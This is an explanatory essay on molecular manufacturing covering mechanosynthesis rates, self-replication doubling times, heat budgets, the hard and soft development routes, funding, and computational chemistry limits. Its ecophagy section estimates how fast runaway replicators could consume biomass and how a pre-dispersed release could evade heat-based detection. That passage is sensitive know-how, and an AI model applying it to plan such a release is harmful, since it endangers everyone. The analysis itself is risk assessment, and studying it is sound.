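A complete molecular machine might contain a billion atoms. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) uses as its basic unit a cube 200 nanometres across, which holds up to 1.4 billion. At two atoms an hour, placing a billion atoms takes about 57,000 years. The assumed hour per pair could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the job would still take about 950 years at one pair a minute, and 16 years at one pair a second.

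A smaller first machine would help. The robot arm in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms, according to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, so a microscope placing a pair of atoms every second could in principle finish one in 23 days. But an arm is only part of a factory, and making two million placements in a row would require a far lower error rate than anyone has achieved.

Moving and imaging take up most of the hour, since the reaction itself is over almost as soon as the atoms are close enough. Mark Friedenbach, commenting on the technical review, blamed the slow pace of today's microscopes on the large piezoelectric parts that move them, which would not hold back a nanoscale arm. He has a good point, because an arm that travels 100 nanometres to the workpiece and 100 back, a million times a second, averages only 0.2 metres per second, slower than walking pace.

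Inspection is harder to speed up. Phoenix's factory gives each fabricator (his word for a small programmable device that does mechanosynthesis) three hours to place 1.4 billion atoms, or about 8 microseconds per atom. That leaves no time for an image after every step, and Phoenix deliberately makes little use of sensors or feedback, relying instead on each operation working the same way every time. CBN's success rates come from operators who check the result after every approach, so the factory needs much more reliable reactions as well as faster arms.

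### Many tools at once

One way to raise output is to run many probes side by side. A project funded by the US Department of Energy set out to develop some of the parts for this, including a faster positioning stage and scanning tunnelling microscopes micro-machined like computer chips. The project aimed to pattern hydrogen-covered silicon, which is similar to the surface CBN builds on.

Arrays like this could be very useful for making the first machines. A million probes, each placing a pair of atoms every second, would place a billion atoms in under ten minutes. But they would produce a million separate parts of a thousand atoms each, and something would still have to pick up the parts and join them. One probe building a billion-atom object by itself would take 16 years, however many other probes were running.

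Microscope arrays made by ordinary chip-making could not supply kilograms of product. If each microscope occupied a square 0.1 millimetres wide, 5 × 10¹⁵ of them would cover 50 square kilometres, and each would have to perform a million operations a second. At one operation a second, the array would need a million times the area, about a third of the Earth's land surface.

Single-use tools would also require a lot of material. CBN's germanium tool is about 20 times as heavy as the two carbon atoms it delivers, so placing a kilogram of carbon this way would use up about 20 kilograms of tools. Chemists could make 20 kilograms of a molecule, though it would be expensive, but the factory would also have to bring each tool to a working arm and take it away afterwards.

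### Growth by doubling

The other way is to have the machines make more machines. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall considers self-reproduction a major requirement for the productivity people expect of molecular manufacturing. He notes that John von Neumann worked out the basic ideas in the 1940s, but that a detailed, mechanically realistic design was still missing.

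If every system makes one copy of itself in time T, the number of systems doubles every T, and going from one to N takes T × log₂N. For N = 5 × 10¹⁵, that takes about 52 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time for 52 doublings |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 17 hours |
| 10,000 seconds | 6 days |
| 12 hours | 26 days |
| 1 week | 1 year |
| 1 month | over 4 years |
| 1 year | 52 years |

Starting with more machines helps little. Having a thousand at the outset instead of one saves only ten doublings, which is about a day at Drexler's speed and ten months at one doubling a month.

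The doubling time is at least A/r, where A is the number of atoms in the whole system divided by the number of tools, and r is the number of atoms each tool places per second. The system includes the frames, pipes, computers and motors as well as the tools. At a million atoms a second, Drexler's doubling time of 10,000 seconds allows ten billion atoms per tool, which looks fairly generous compared with the 1.4 billion atoms in Phoenix's fabricator. But if each tool places only a thousand atoms a second, the same system takes nearly four months to double, and 52 doublings take over 16 years.

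Failures slow growth too. If half of all new machines do not work, each cycle multiplies the population by 1.5 instead of 2, and the job takes 89 cycles instead of 52, which is tolerable. If half of the old machines also break down in each cycle, the population stops growing.

Growth also requires a complete system, one that can make every part of itself that people cannot supply in bulk. People can supply feedstock, electricity and instructions, and chemists can make some 10²¹ identical small molecules in a single flask, but parts that have to be built atom by atom cannot be supplied in bulk. Suppose a billion-atom machine could make 99 per cent of its own structure, but a microscope had to place the last ten million atoms at two an hour. Each copy would then take about 570 years. Building the first complete system is therefore likely to be the slow part of the undertaking, and the system's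 doubling time cannot be used to estimate how long that will take.

Phoenix's paper gives the most detailed description of a complete factory. Each fabricator makes one 200-nanometre block, and simple cranes then join eight blocks into one twice as wide. After nineteen rounds of this joining, the product is 10.5 centimetres across. The smallest production units have about three spare fabricators for every five in use, so that scattered failures do not stop work. According to the summary in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the factory would weigh 10 kilograms or less without its coolant, make 4 kilograms of product in three hours, and be able to duplicate itself in as little as twelve hours.

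Phoenix argued that the factory, apart from its chemistry, was within reach of engineers in 2003. He may have been right, since most of the design is one small unit repeated many times. But he assumed a working fabricator and acknowledged that nobody had a complete design for one. Jacob Rintamaki, who wrote the technical review, found nothing very unusual in the mathematics of Drexler's factory, but said he would stay sceptical about assembling large objects until he saw it done.

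### What bacteria show

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can double in about 20 minutes with plenty of food, so molecular machinery can copy a complete system faster than Drexler's factory would. The cell contains tens of billions of atoms, excluding water. Each ribosome adds only about 20 amino acids a second, but a fast-growing cell has tens of thousands of ribosomes working at once. A short doubling time therefore does not require every device to perform a million operations a second.

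*E. coli*'s parts also mostly assemble themselves in water, which rigid parts in a vacuum would not do. A bacterium can copy itself, and genetic engineers can modify it to make some proteins and small molecules, but they can't make it build a computer or a gearbox.

Small organisms tend to reproduce faster than large ones. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the rule that replication time grows as the fourth root of mass, so an organism 10,000 times lighter takes about a tenth of the time. Extending the rule to a machine 600 times lighter than *E. coli* suggests that it might copy itself in about four minutes, but mycoplasmas, among the smallest bacteria known, take an hour or more to divide. The rule describes how living things share out resources, so it is little help in predicting how fast a machine made of diamond would copy itself.

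Bacteria also show how exponential growth ends. If a single cell's descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days, but in practice a culture runs out of food or poisons itself with waste within hours.

### The heat budget

A factory that builds quickly must also shed heat quickly. Losing one electronvolt per atom placed releases about 8 megajoules (MJ) of heat per kilogram of carbon. Published designs differ enormously in how much heat they release. According to the technical review, Drexler calculated that a one-kilogram system could build a kilogram of product in about an hour while giving off 1.1 kilowatts. Phoenix allows far more heat. An early assembler by Merkle and Freitas is at the wasteful end, based on the energy use estimated in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

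| Design | Heat per kilogram built | Loss per atom | Heat output when building 1 kg in 10,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nanosystems* factory | 4 MJ | 0.5 eV | 0.4 kW |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | 500 MJ | about 60 eV | 50 kW |
| Merkle–Freitas assembler | 3,800–15,000 MJ | about 470–1,900 eV | 380–1,500 kW |

Phoenix's figure is a reasoned guess. He allows about 25 electronvolts per atom for friction, 6 for chemistry and 6 for computing, then adds a margin. The chemical loss depends on how stiff the machine is. When a bond forms, it pulls the tool and the workpiece together. A stiff drive can resist the pull and recover the energy, but in a soft one the parts snap together and the energy becomes heat. Ratchets waste energy in a similar way, which is why Phoenix avoids them.

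His factory would produce about 200 kilowatts of heat while making 4 kilograms of product in three hours. A slurry of tiny encapsulated ice particles, pumped through at a little under two litres a second, would carry the heat away. Drawing as much power as a small office block would be awkward for a desktop appliance, but it is physically possible.

The friction estimate is the weakest part of this budget, since nobody can estimate friction reliably without a detailed design. If drag turned out to be 100 times greater, the factory could still work, but it would have to run ten times more slowly to keep its frictional heat output the same. A doubling time of 12 hours would become five days, and 52 doublings would take about 260 days instead of 26.

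Energy supply also limits growth at large scales. Thirty more doublings would take a one-kilogram factory to a million tonnes, in under four days at Drexler's speed. At Phoenix's figure for energy use, the last of those doublings would need about 27 trillion watts. Humanity used about 12 trillion watts in 1998, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. At Drexler's figure, the last doubling would still need about 200 billion watts, the output of some 200 large power stations, so the power supply would limit growth long before that point.

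### A factory and a free-living replicator

All of these calculations assume that somebody supplies the factory with purified hydrocarbons, electricity, coolant and instructions. Drexler introduced the word "autoproductive" in 2004 for systems that can copy themselves only with outside help, because they are deliberately designed without some essential function. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls the word somewhat opaque, but the distinction is useful because an autoproductive factory stops growing when its owner shuts off the hydrocarbon supply.

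The free-living replicator in the grey goo stories has no such owner. It has to find and digest its own food and generate its own power, and all the machinery for this has to fit inside something about the size of a bacterium.

One chemical objection to a self-replicating machine that feeds on leaves and soil is that digestion and construction need incompatible conditions. Leaves and soil contain thousands of kinds of molecules, and the machine must pick out the useful ones and turn them into feedstock and fuel. Cells do this with enzymes, which change shape as they grip a molecule. Enzymes need to be flexible, and at outdoor temperatures they shake too much to serve as the tip of a precise arm. Building diamond also involves intermediates so reactive that they would destroy an enzyme. The machine would therefore need a wet part for digestion and a dry part for construction, and the constant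 transfer of material between them might let water or gas into the dry part. On this view, the wet part is already more or less a living cell, and the dry part only slows it down. The machine could also run out of materials, since a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae, and a machine with many metal parts would run short sooner.

This is a strong argument that a diamond machine would lose to bacteria in a race to eat and multiply. It does not show that the machine is impossible, because some of its steps rest on the assumption that a machine must work as a cell does. One such assumption is that a tool must flex like an enzyme to detect whether a reaction has happened. CBN's operators check by taking an image after each approach, although their microscope is vastly larger than a bacterium. A designer could also change several things together, perhaps sending power through the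 wall mechanically instead of carrying fuel molecules across it.

A replicator does not have to multiply faster than bacteria to do harm. Some biologists worry about mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of ordinary life. Nobody has made them yet. They would probably grow no faster than natural bacteria, but predators and immune systems might fail to recognise them. A slowly replicating machine that nothing could digest might be dangerous for the same reason.

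### How fast could it spread?

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked how quickly self-replicating nanomachines could consume the living world, a process he called ecophagy. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would have the mass of about a billion hydrogen atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. In theory, it and its copies could consume all living things in about 10,000 seconds. Growing from one such machine to the mass of all living things, roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms, takes about 110 doublings, or 11,000 seconds at 100 seconds each.

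Freitas argued that the heat from a fast outbreak would reveal the machines early enough that defenders could act before serious damage was done. He assumed that the machines would use about 100 MJ for each kilogram they converted. Converting everything would then release about 10²³ joules, and doing so in 10,000 seconds would heat the Earth about 60 times as strongly as sunlight does. To limit global warming to about 4 °C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, the machines would have to spread the work over about 20 months.

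The 20-month estimate depends heavily on how much energy is assumed to be needed per kilogram built. At the 4 MJ per kilogram of Drexler's factory, it would fall to less than one month. But a machine breaking down wood in the open is unlikely to be as efficient as a factory supplied with pure gas. Its fuel would also limit it, since burning a kilogram of dry wood releases only about 18 MJ. With the energy use Freitas assumes, a machine without another power source would have to burn more than five kilograms of wood for every kilogram it built.

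Finney raised a more serious objection on a mailing list soon afterwards. If somebody first scattered the machines widely, there would be no obvious hot spots, and the world as a whole would not warm by 4 °C until they had converted about a millionth of all biomass. Global temperatures would then reach 100 °C after six or seven more doublings, which take about 11 minutes at 100 seconds each. Finney's numbers are sound, since a billion kilograms of machines doubling every 100 seconds would release about 10¹⁵ watts, close to Freitas's threshold, and six or seven doublings later they would give off nearly as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun. Peter McCluskey also doubted that heat would limit the machines as much as Freitas assumed, and listed three ways they might spread faster.

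Finney's scenario needs the 100-second doubling time to hold outdoors, all over the world at once. Another message in the same discussion explained that it might not, because only the machines at the edge of a growing colony can reach fresh food. Those in the middle must stop or eat their neighbours, so the colony spreads at a steady speed instead of doubling. The machines could avoid this by travelling before they feed, but each generation would have to travel farther than the last, so the travelling time would increase with every cycle.

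So detection by heat protects well against a careless or local outbreak but poorly against one planned and dispersed in advance. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts that Freitas thought effective countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected that a worldwide shield of defensive machines looked dangerous in itself.

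In interviews with Open Philanthropy, Drexler and Phoenix both considered runaway replicators physically possible, and Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make them eventually. But both expected other risks, such as cheap mass-produced weapons, to arrive earlier and matter more. Jones and Marblestone thought a grey goo catastrophe was distant and perhaps unlikely.

Deploying large numbers of small machines outdoors also does not require free-living replication. A factory could do all the copying indoors and release devices that cannot reproduce. Those devices would still have to survive dirt, water and weather, but they would not have to break down material from their surroundings.

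## Two routes from present tools: scanning probes and biological molecules

A factory that can copy itself in a day is useful only after someone has built the first one with existing tools. The hard route starts from scanning-probe microscopes, which handle only a few atoms at a time. The soft route starts from proteins and DNA, which assemble themselves by the billion but are flexible and mostly work in water.

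Open Philanthropy found that Drexler, Richard Jones and Adam Marblestone thought the soft route, which starts with biological molecules, was more promising, while Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard route, which starts with scanning probes. Drexler, the best-known advocate of diamondoid machinery, and Jones, one of his main critics, therefore agree on where to start but disagree about what it will lead to.

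### The hard route

To get from a microscope to a factory, researchers would need to achieve roughly the following:

1. a wider set of reactions, covering more elements and more kinds of bond;
2. tools that can be reloaded and used again;
3. parts that rise from the surface in three dimensions;
4. automation, so that nobody has to supervise each step;
5. many probes working in parallel;
6. a first machine that makes parts for other machines.

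The stages overlap, and a group could automate its microscope long before it had all the reactions it needed. In 2026 most of the progress is still in adding reactions. CBN has published four operations, all on silicon. Blue and colleagues expect to try building blocks other than carbon pairs, and more intricate movements than the straight approach and retreat they have used so far. The new movements could matter as much as the new building blocks, since some tools need them. Drexler's carbene tool, for example, has to twist before it pulls.

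No one has a general-purpose reloadable tool. The closest thing is a method that Sugimoto and colleagues published in 2008, in which an atom at the tip of a force microscope swaps places with an atom in the surface. They repeated the swap to write patterns of silicon into a layer of tin, and each swap left the tip ready for the next. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) review two decades of work by Moriarty's group. They describe such a recyclable tip as particularly sought after, but they think the exchange depends on a lucky match between tin and silicon that is not readily found in other materials.

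Work on three-dimensional parts is at an early stage, as the same review shows. Moriarty's group loads a tip with copper by pushing it several nanometres into a copper surface, then presses it down gently to leave atoms behind. In one run the tip put down five single atoms in a row, but the group calls this the exception, because the tip usually leaves a clump of two or three atoms before long. Other laboratories have managed hundreds of single-atom transfers more consistently. Moriarty's group made a compact triangle of three copper atoms by adding atoms from above, whereas sliding a third atom along the surface towards a pair had always produced a straight line. There is tentative evidence that a fourth atom can sit out of the plane of the other three, which would make about the smallest three-dimensional object possible.

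In July 2018 the US Department of Energy began funding a more ambitious attempt at the University of California, Los Angeles. The department's *A Radical Tool for 3D Atomically Precise Sculpting* describes a plan similar to CBN's arrangement. A microscope tip moves around a reactive molecule fixed to a surface, and the molecule pulls unwanted atoms off the tip until it is perfectly sharp. The project was due to remove its first atoms by 2020. Cowie and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by the project's leader, James Gimzewski, and others on transferring single gold atoms with a carbon radical, but they still describe building reliably outward from a surface as a key challenge.

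### Letting software run the microscope

Automation has advanced further, though on an easier task. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that used machine learning to slide carbon monoxide molecules across copper. One program finds the molecules in each image. Another chooses the voltage, current and tip speed. After every move, it receives a score of 100 if the molecule reaches its target, or at most 10 if the molecule only gets closer. The team first trained this second program on recorded moves, many made with random settings, and then let it adjust itself during construction.

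The system built a lattice of 37 molecules whose electrons behaved like those in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), this took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, or about 24 attempts and 40 minutes per molecule. The article reports that the system ran for more than 25 hours without an operator, but also that somebody still had to step in to repair the tip. Narasimha and colleagues call their method semi-automated, and they had to retrain the program when they fitted a new tip.

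Mistakes are easier to correct when sliding carbon monoxide than in mechanosynthesis. The molecules stick weakly to the copper, so the program can push a misplaced one again, as it evidently did many times. A misplaced carbon pair bonded to silicon may be impossible to remove. But CBN's method might avoid the problem that prevented full automation at Oak Ridge, because the microscope can move to a fresh tool molecule instead of waiting for a person to restore a metal tip. Blue and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help classify the images that show a tool's state. A system that places carbon overnight without supervision seems a reasonable next goal, and it would help with every later stage.

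Work on parallel probes has produced little beyond plans and components. Nobody has reached the last stage, a machine that makes parts of machines.

### A product along the way

A long development programme is easier to fund if its early stages produce something useful. For the hard route, the useful early products are likely to be quantum devices in silicon.

These devices rely on the hydrogen patterning that the National Research Council committee cited in 2006. According to *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data* (2025), an experimenter removes hydrogen from chosen sites with 3 to 8 volts, then lets in a little phosphine or arsine gas, which leaves phosphorus or arsenic atoms there. These atoms change how the silicon conducts, and a single atom can serve as part of a quantum computer.

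Joseph Lyding of the University of Illinois pioneered the hydrogen patterning in the 1990s. Lyding (2025) points out in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* that after 30 years it is still the only way to fabricate on silicon with atomic resolution, and scanning-probe efforts around the world to build silicon quantum computers depend on it. The patterns survive at room temperature. Barrera and colleagues found that one of CBN's tool molecules can do the same kind of patterning with voltage pulses, and could do it rapidly because the molecule is reusable.

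This gives the hard route customers, trained people and better microscopes, but it does less for the chemistry. A quantum device needs no mechanically made bonds, because electrons remove the hydrogen and a gas supplies the new atoms. A company could therefore do well in this business for decades without developing any new reaction that a nanofactory needs. Ordinary chip-making might also reach the atomic scale eventually. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the chapter on molecular manufacturing in the National Research Council's review, estimated that this would take about 40 years if the smallest features kept halving in size every five years. But it warned that silicon transistors would stop working before then, which could remove the reason to continue.

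### The soft route

The soft route, which Drexler proposed in 1981, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the hard route. It can produce vast numbers of large, complicated objects from the start, but it gives little control over individual strong bonds after the parts come together.

Cells provide the best evidence that self-assembly can produce a working machine. The National Research Council notes that the bacterial ribosome, which consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules, assembles itself in a test tube under the right conditions. Nobody has to position the parts, because each one's shape and stickiness lead it to the right neighbours. However, the proteins themselves have to be made by existing ribosomes.

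DNA is the easiest material to design with, because its strands pair up by simple rules. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology mixed a strand of viral DNA about 7,000 letters long with some 200 short strands. He designed each short strand to bind to separate stretches of the long one and pull them together. When he heated the mixture and let it cool, the long strand folded into the intended shape, such as a square or a five-pointed star about 100 nanometres across. He called the method DNA origami.

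One of these shapes contains roughly half a million atoms, and a tenth of a millilitre of solution at a typical concentration holds about 600 billion copies. CBN's microscope, by contrast, makes its 18-atom patterns one at a time.

But the copies are not all perfect. In 2018, Strauss and colleagues found that the proportion of strands present in DNA origami ranged from 48 per cent at the edges to 95 per cent in the centre. If 200 strands each had a 95 per cent chance of being present, only about one copy in 28,000 would be complete. The shape usually survives because neighbouring strands hold it together. DNA origami is therefore a good scaffold, but it falls well short of having every atom in its specified place.

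DNA can also form moving machines. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group built an assembly line on a DNA origami track, where a DNA walker passed three stations that each held a gold particle. The experimenters could set each station to release its particle to the walker or keep it, so the line could make eight different products. They had to add fresh DNA strands to drive every step, which is slow. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich instead used electric fields to switch a DNA arm's position in milliseconds.

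Chemists have made smaller machines without any biological parts. In 2013, David Leigh's group, then at the University of Manchester, reported one that imitates a ribosome. A ring travels along a rod-shaped molecule, picks up three amino acids in the order they are attached to it, and joins them into a chain. Around a billion billion copies working at once made a few milligrams of product. The machine takes hours to form each bond, and because the rod fixes the order of the amino acids, a new product requires a new rod. In 2017 the group described a machine with an arm that swings a molecule between two reactive sites. Depending on the sequence of commands, it makes one of four versions of the product that differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space. The operators send the commands by changing the chemicals in the solution, so every machine in the flask does the same thing.

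Machines made from biological molecules are modest, but they carry out programmed chemical steps in large numbers and at ordinary temperatures, and scanning probes can't yet do either.

### Proteins designed by AI

Protein design has changed most since 1981. Drexler was right that designers could find sequences that fold predictably. Typically, one program generates a shape, another finds an amino acid sequence that should fold into it, and a third predicts how that sequence will fold, so designers can discard doubtful candidates before making any.

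Most published tests concern binders, proteins meant to stick to a chosen target. A few years ago designers often had to test thousands of candidates to find a handful that worked. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported testing up to 20 antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model against each of 52 targets. About 16 per cent of the antibodies bound to their targets, and half of the targets had at least one that did. Among miniproteins, which are smaller and more compact, 68 per cent bound. Pacesa and colleagues published their BindCraft software in *Nature* the same year and reported success rates between 10 and 100 per cent, depending on the target.

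Binders matter for manufacturing because the parts of a self-assembling machine must recognise one another, but binding alone does not make anything. Enzymes are closer to what a factory needs, but they are harder to design because they must hold the reacting atoms in the right places throughout a reaction. Lauko and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that they had designed enzymes from scratch to split esters, a common type of molecule. The best had a catalytic efficiency of 2.2 × 10⁵ per molar per second, which is about average for a natural enzyme, although the esters were unusually easy to split. X-ray measurements of the proteins' backbones matched the designs to within 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom.

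That is impressive precision for a large molecule, but it applies to the protein's average shape in a crystal. In water, a protein keeps moving around its average shape. The designers were also copying a reaction that already occurs in nature, whereas a machine to build stiff solids would need reactions that no known enzyme carries out.

The soft route can also borrow working motors from cells. The National Research Council describes one group that engineered a rotary motor protein to stop when zinc was added and start again when the zinc was removed. Designers now have connectors, simple catalysts, scaffolds and a motor with a switch. But nobody has reported a machine that combines these parts to pick up building blocks and put them wherever a program directs in three dimensions, which would be the soft route's first real assembler.

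### From soft machines to hard ones

*Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) lists artificial molecular machines, folded DNA, AI-designed proteins and automated laboratories among the existing foundations for Drexler's vision, but calls the nanofactory itself a long-term goal. Most of these foundations belong to the soft route, so they support a diamondoid factory only if flexible, wet machines can build stiff, dry ones.

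Proteins are too soft to aim a tool at a single atom, and the fragments used to build diamond would react with water and probably with the protein too.

Drexler proposes making the change in stages, with each generation of machines building the next from a somewhat stiffer material. Early machines could place larger blocks instead of single atoms. Suppose a block two nanometres wide drops into place whenever the machine brings it within half a nanometre of the right spot. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of only 0.1 newtons per metre would miss about 1 per cent of the time in any given direction. An arm ten times as stiff would almost never miss. So a soft machine could plausibly assemble stiffer blocks into a better arm, which could then handle smaller blocks.

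Some suitable materials exist. The National Research Council describes synthetic chains made from bis-amino acids, whose units are joined by two bonds instead of one. The chain can't flex as a protein can, so it takes on a rigid shape without having to fold. Minerals might come next. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, build shells of silica in water at ordinary temperatures, and molluscs build theirs from crystals of calcium carbonate. Both use proteins to guide the process, so the step from protein to a stiff solid has a precedent in nature.

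But a diatom controls the shape of its shell rather than the position of each atom, and its silica has no regular crystal structure. Silica and seashell also form readily in water, whereas diamond does not. Drexler's sequence makes each step smaller, but at some point the machines would still have to leave the water and use a different kind of chemistry. They would need to be stiff and tough enough to work in those conditions before they could make the materials best suited to them.

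Jones told Open Philanthropy that he doubted whether hard systems could be developed from soft ones. His doubt fits his wider view that soft machines work because they exploit water, stickiness and random motion. If he is right, better soft machines would not necessarily bring engineers closer to hard ones, because much of what they learned would not apply without water. Neither Jones nor Drexler can point to an experiment that settles the matter. A useful test would be to have a soft machine assemble a stiffer part, fit that part into a second machine, and show that the second machine places smaller blocks more accurately than the first. Doing this even once would be strong evidence for Drexler's plan.

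The hard route avoids the problem because it starts with dry, stiff materials, which is a good reason to take Moriarty's preference seriously, but its output is tiny. Researchers may be able to combine the two routes. The National Research Council points out that in hydrogen patterning, ordinary chemistry supplies the flat silicon, the hydrogen layer and the sharp tip, and the microscope only removes the chosen atoms. CBN likewise relies on chemists to make its tools in flasks. A mixed route would go further by extending Freitas and Merkle's idea of ready-made parts to rigid pieces with hundreds or thousands of atoms. No protein machine would have to work with diamond. This looks more promising than either route alone, although the probes would still be slow.

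### Would soft machines be enough?

It may not be necessary to move from soft technology, built from biological molecules, to hard technology. A mature soft technology would inherit the ability to multiply, which the hard route has no clear way to get. Cells already copy all their own machinery, and engineers can grow proteins in tanks by the tonne.

Biological molecules would also suit many of the products that people want first. The Department of Energy expects the early uses of atomically precise manufacturing to include catalysts with specific structures, more selective membranes, and sensors for traces of chemicals. Proteins are good at all three. The National Research Council reports that researchers have already modified proteins to detect explosives and poison gas, and have enclosed enzymes in porous solids so that they work in harsher conditions. If soft machines supply these products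 first, they could take much of the early market that might have funded hard machines.

Biological molecules limit the machines built from them because they are soft and sensitive to heat. Diamond is several hundred times as stiff as a typical protein, and most proteins fail well below the temperature of a hot oven. Soft machines also depend on molecules drifting into place, which makes them far slower than the devices Drexler describes. A soft technology could grow a strong fibre or a tree-sized structure, but it could not make a kilogram of diamond in three hours, and its computers would be far slower than silicon ones. It might still help to make fast computers, since DNA origami can serve as a template for arranging electronic parts on a surface.

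Whether soft machines are enough therefore depends on the job. A great deal of evidence, including every living thing, shows that they work. But that evidence does not extend to the speeds, strengths and computing power in *Nanosystems*, which all assume stiff machinery. A plan that needs those figures must either use soft machines to build stiff ones or take the hard route from the start.

### Who pays for the work

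The largest known effort aimed directly at atomically precise manufacturing is a project of the Canadian Bank Note Company (CBN), which prints currency and passports. One intended use was security features too fine to forge. The Canadian government put 40 million Canadian dollars towards the project's cost of 220 million, and the project was expected to create 469 jobs (Government of Canada, *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). It was to last five years (Henderson, *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, 2019).

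Jones had estimated that spending about 150 million US dollars over ten years would make the field grow significantly, and CBN alone planned to spend slightly more than that in five years. The government announcement mentioned manufacturing on a commercial scale. Seven years later, the company is still placing carbon two atoms at a time. Its results are the best anyone has achieved, so the slow progress reflects the difficulty of the early stages more than the company's performance.

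Other money for scanning-probe work comes mainly from people who want quantum devices. The Department of Energy funded the Oak Ridge experiments under a programme on quantum information. Most money for protein design comes from medicine, which helps to explain why the best-tested designs are antibodies and other binders. Groups set up to promote Drexler's ideas have had very little by comparison; the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, for example, took in $2,194 in 2013.

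Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress was stalling because researchers could not agree on whether the technology was feasible or how to reach it. Jones thought the main reason was that the science is difficult. CBN's experience supports Jones on the hard route, because the company had a clear goal and plenty of money and still needed years to place its first carbon atoms. Drexler has a better case on the soft route, where drug developers have little reason to pay for a protein machine that builds stiffer machines, and none of the programmes described here aims to make one.

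## How far computation can replace experiment

CBN needed years and a large budget to find a few tools that work on silicon. An AI that could calculate how a tool would behave would need far fewer experiments, and the boldest plans assume that it would need almost none. It would not need new laws of physics. In 1926, Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons in atoms and molecules. With small corrections, the equation is accurate enough for nearly all of chemistry, but it is hard to solve.

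### Why nobody solves the equation exactly

The solution to Schrödinger's equation is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Electrons repel one another, so a program cannot solve for each one separately and then combine the results.

Suppose a program stores a wavefunction on a coarse grid, with ten points in each of the three directions. One electron has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million combinations of positions, and N electrons have 10³ᴺ. The pair of carbon atoms that CBN's tool delivers has 12 electrons, so its wavefunction takes 10³⁶ numbers to store. A benzene ring, with 42 electrons, takes 10¹²⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a billion times as much memory could handle only three more electrons.

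Chemists therefore use approximations. The most trusted, coupled cluster theory, includes the most important ways electrons avoid one another and ignores the rest. For small molecules with simple electronic structures, it usually comes within about 0.04 electronvolts of the true energy, a standard called chemical accuracy. But the computing time for its usual form grows with the seventh power of the size of the molecule, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long.

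### What density functional theory leaves out

DFT works with the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space, instead of the wavefunction. On the same coarse grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density in principle determines a system's lowest energy, but their proof does not supply the formula for calculating that energy from the density. Chemists have proposed hundreds of approximations to one part of the formula, the exchange-correlation functional, which has to account for the way electrons avoid one another.

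The cost of an ordinary DFT calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. If 100 atoms take an hour, larger systems take the following times:

| Number of atoms | Time for one calculation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 114 years |
| 4 million (the robot arm in *Nanosystems*) | 7 billion years |

When computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only ten times as many atoms. Some methods scale better for certain materials, but each calculation still covers only one arrangement of the atoms. To follow their motion, a program has to recalculate the forces for about every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of simulated motion. A tool that performs a million operations a second takes a billion femtoseconds per operation, so simulating one operation would require about a billion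 recalculations.

In practice, researchers model a few atoms with a more accurate method and the rest with a rougher one. Cowie and colleagues simulated their tool by combining DFT with a quantum method that needs much less computation. They also had to choose one of several ways the tool's legs might have attached to the silicon, and they present the result as a representative example.

The approximation matters more for some questions than for others. DFT usually predicts the shapes of stable molecules very well, but its simplest versions underestimate silicon's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, by about half. That would be a serious error for anyone designing the electric motor that *Nanosystems* describes only in outline.

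Errors in energy matter most for reactions, because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. Drexler's target of one wrong outcome in a trillion at room temperature requires the barrier to the wrong reaction to be about 0.7 electronvolts higher than the barrier to the right one. If a calculation overestimates that difference by 0.2 electronvolts, a common error for DFT, the wrong reaction happens about 2,000 times as often as planned. By contrast, if an arm is 20 per cent less stiff than calculated, its typical position error grows by only 12 per cent. Mechanical properties are therefore much easier to design from calculations than chemical ones.

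An AI might well find better approximations, but there is a limit to how general they can be. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that no efficient method can compute the exact functional for every system, unless some problems that computer scientists think are hard even for quantum computers turn out to be easy. Greater intelligence would not get around this. But the theorem covers all systems, including very contrived ones, so it does not rule out an excellent approximation for the molecules a designer wants to use.

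### Learned force fields and functionals

Machine learning has made these calculations much faster. A learned force field is a program trained on many DFT results to predict the forces on atoms from their positions, without modeling the electrons. In 2025 a group led by Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a training set of more than 100 million DFT calculations, covering 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. Force fields trained on such data can run about 10,000 times faster than DFT, and their running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. In 2023 a Harvard group used a learned force field to simulate the protein shell of HIV in water, a system of 44 million atoms. The robot arm in *Nanosystems* has about a tenth as many atoms, so size alone no longer prevents anyone from simulating a molecular machine.

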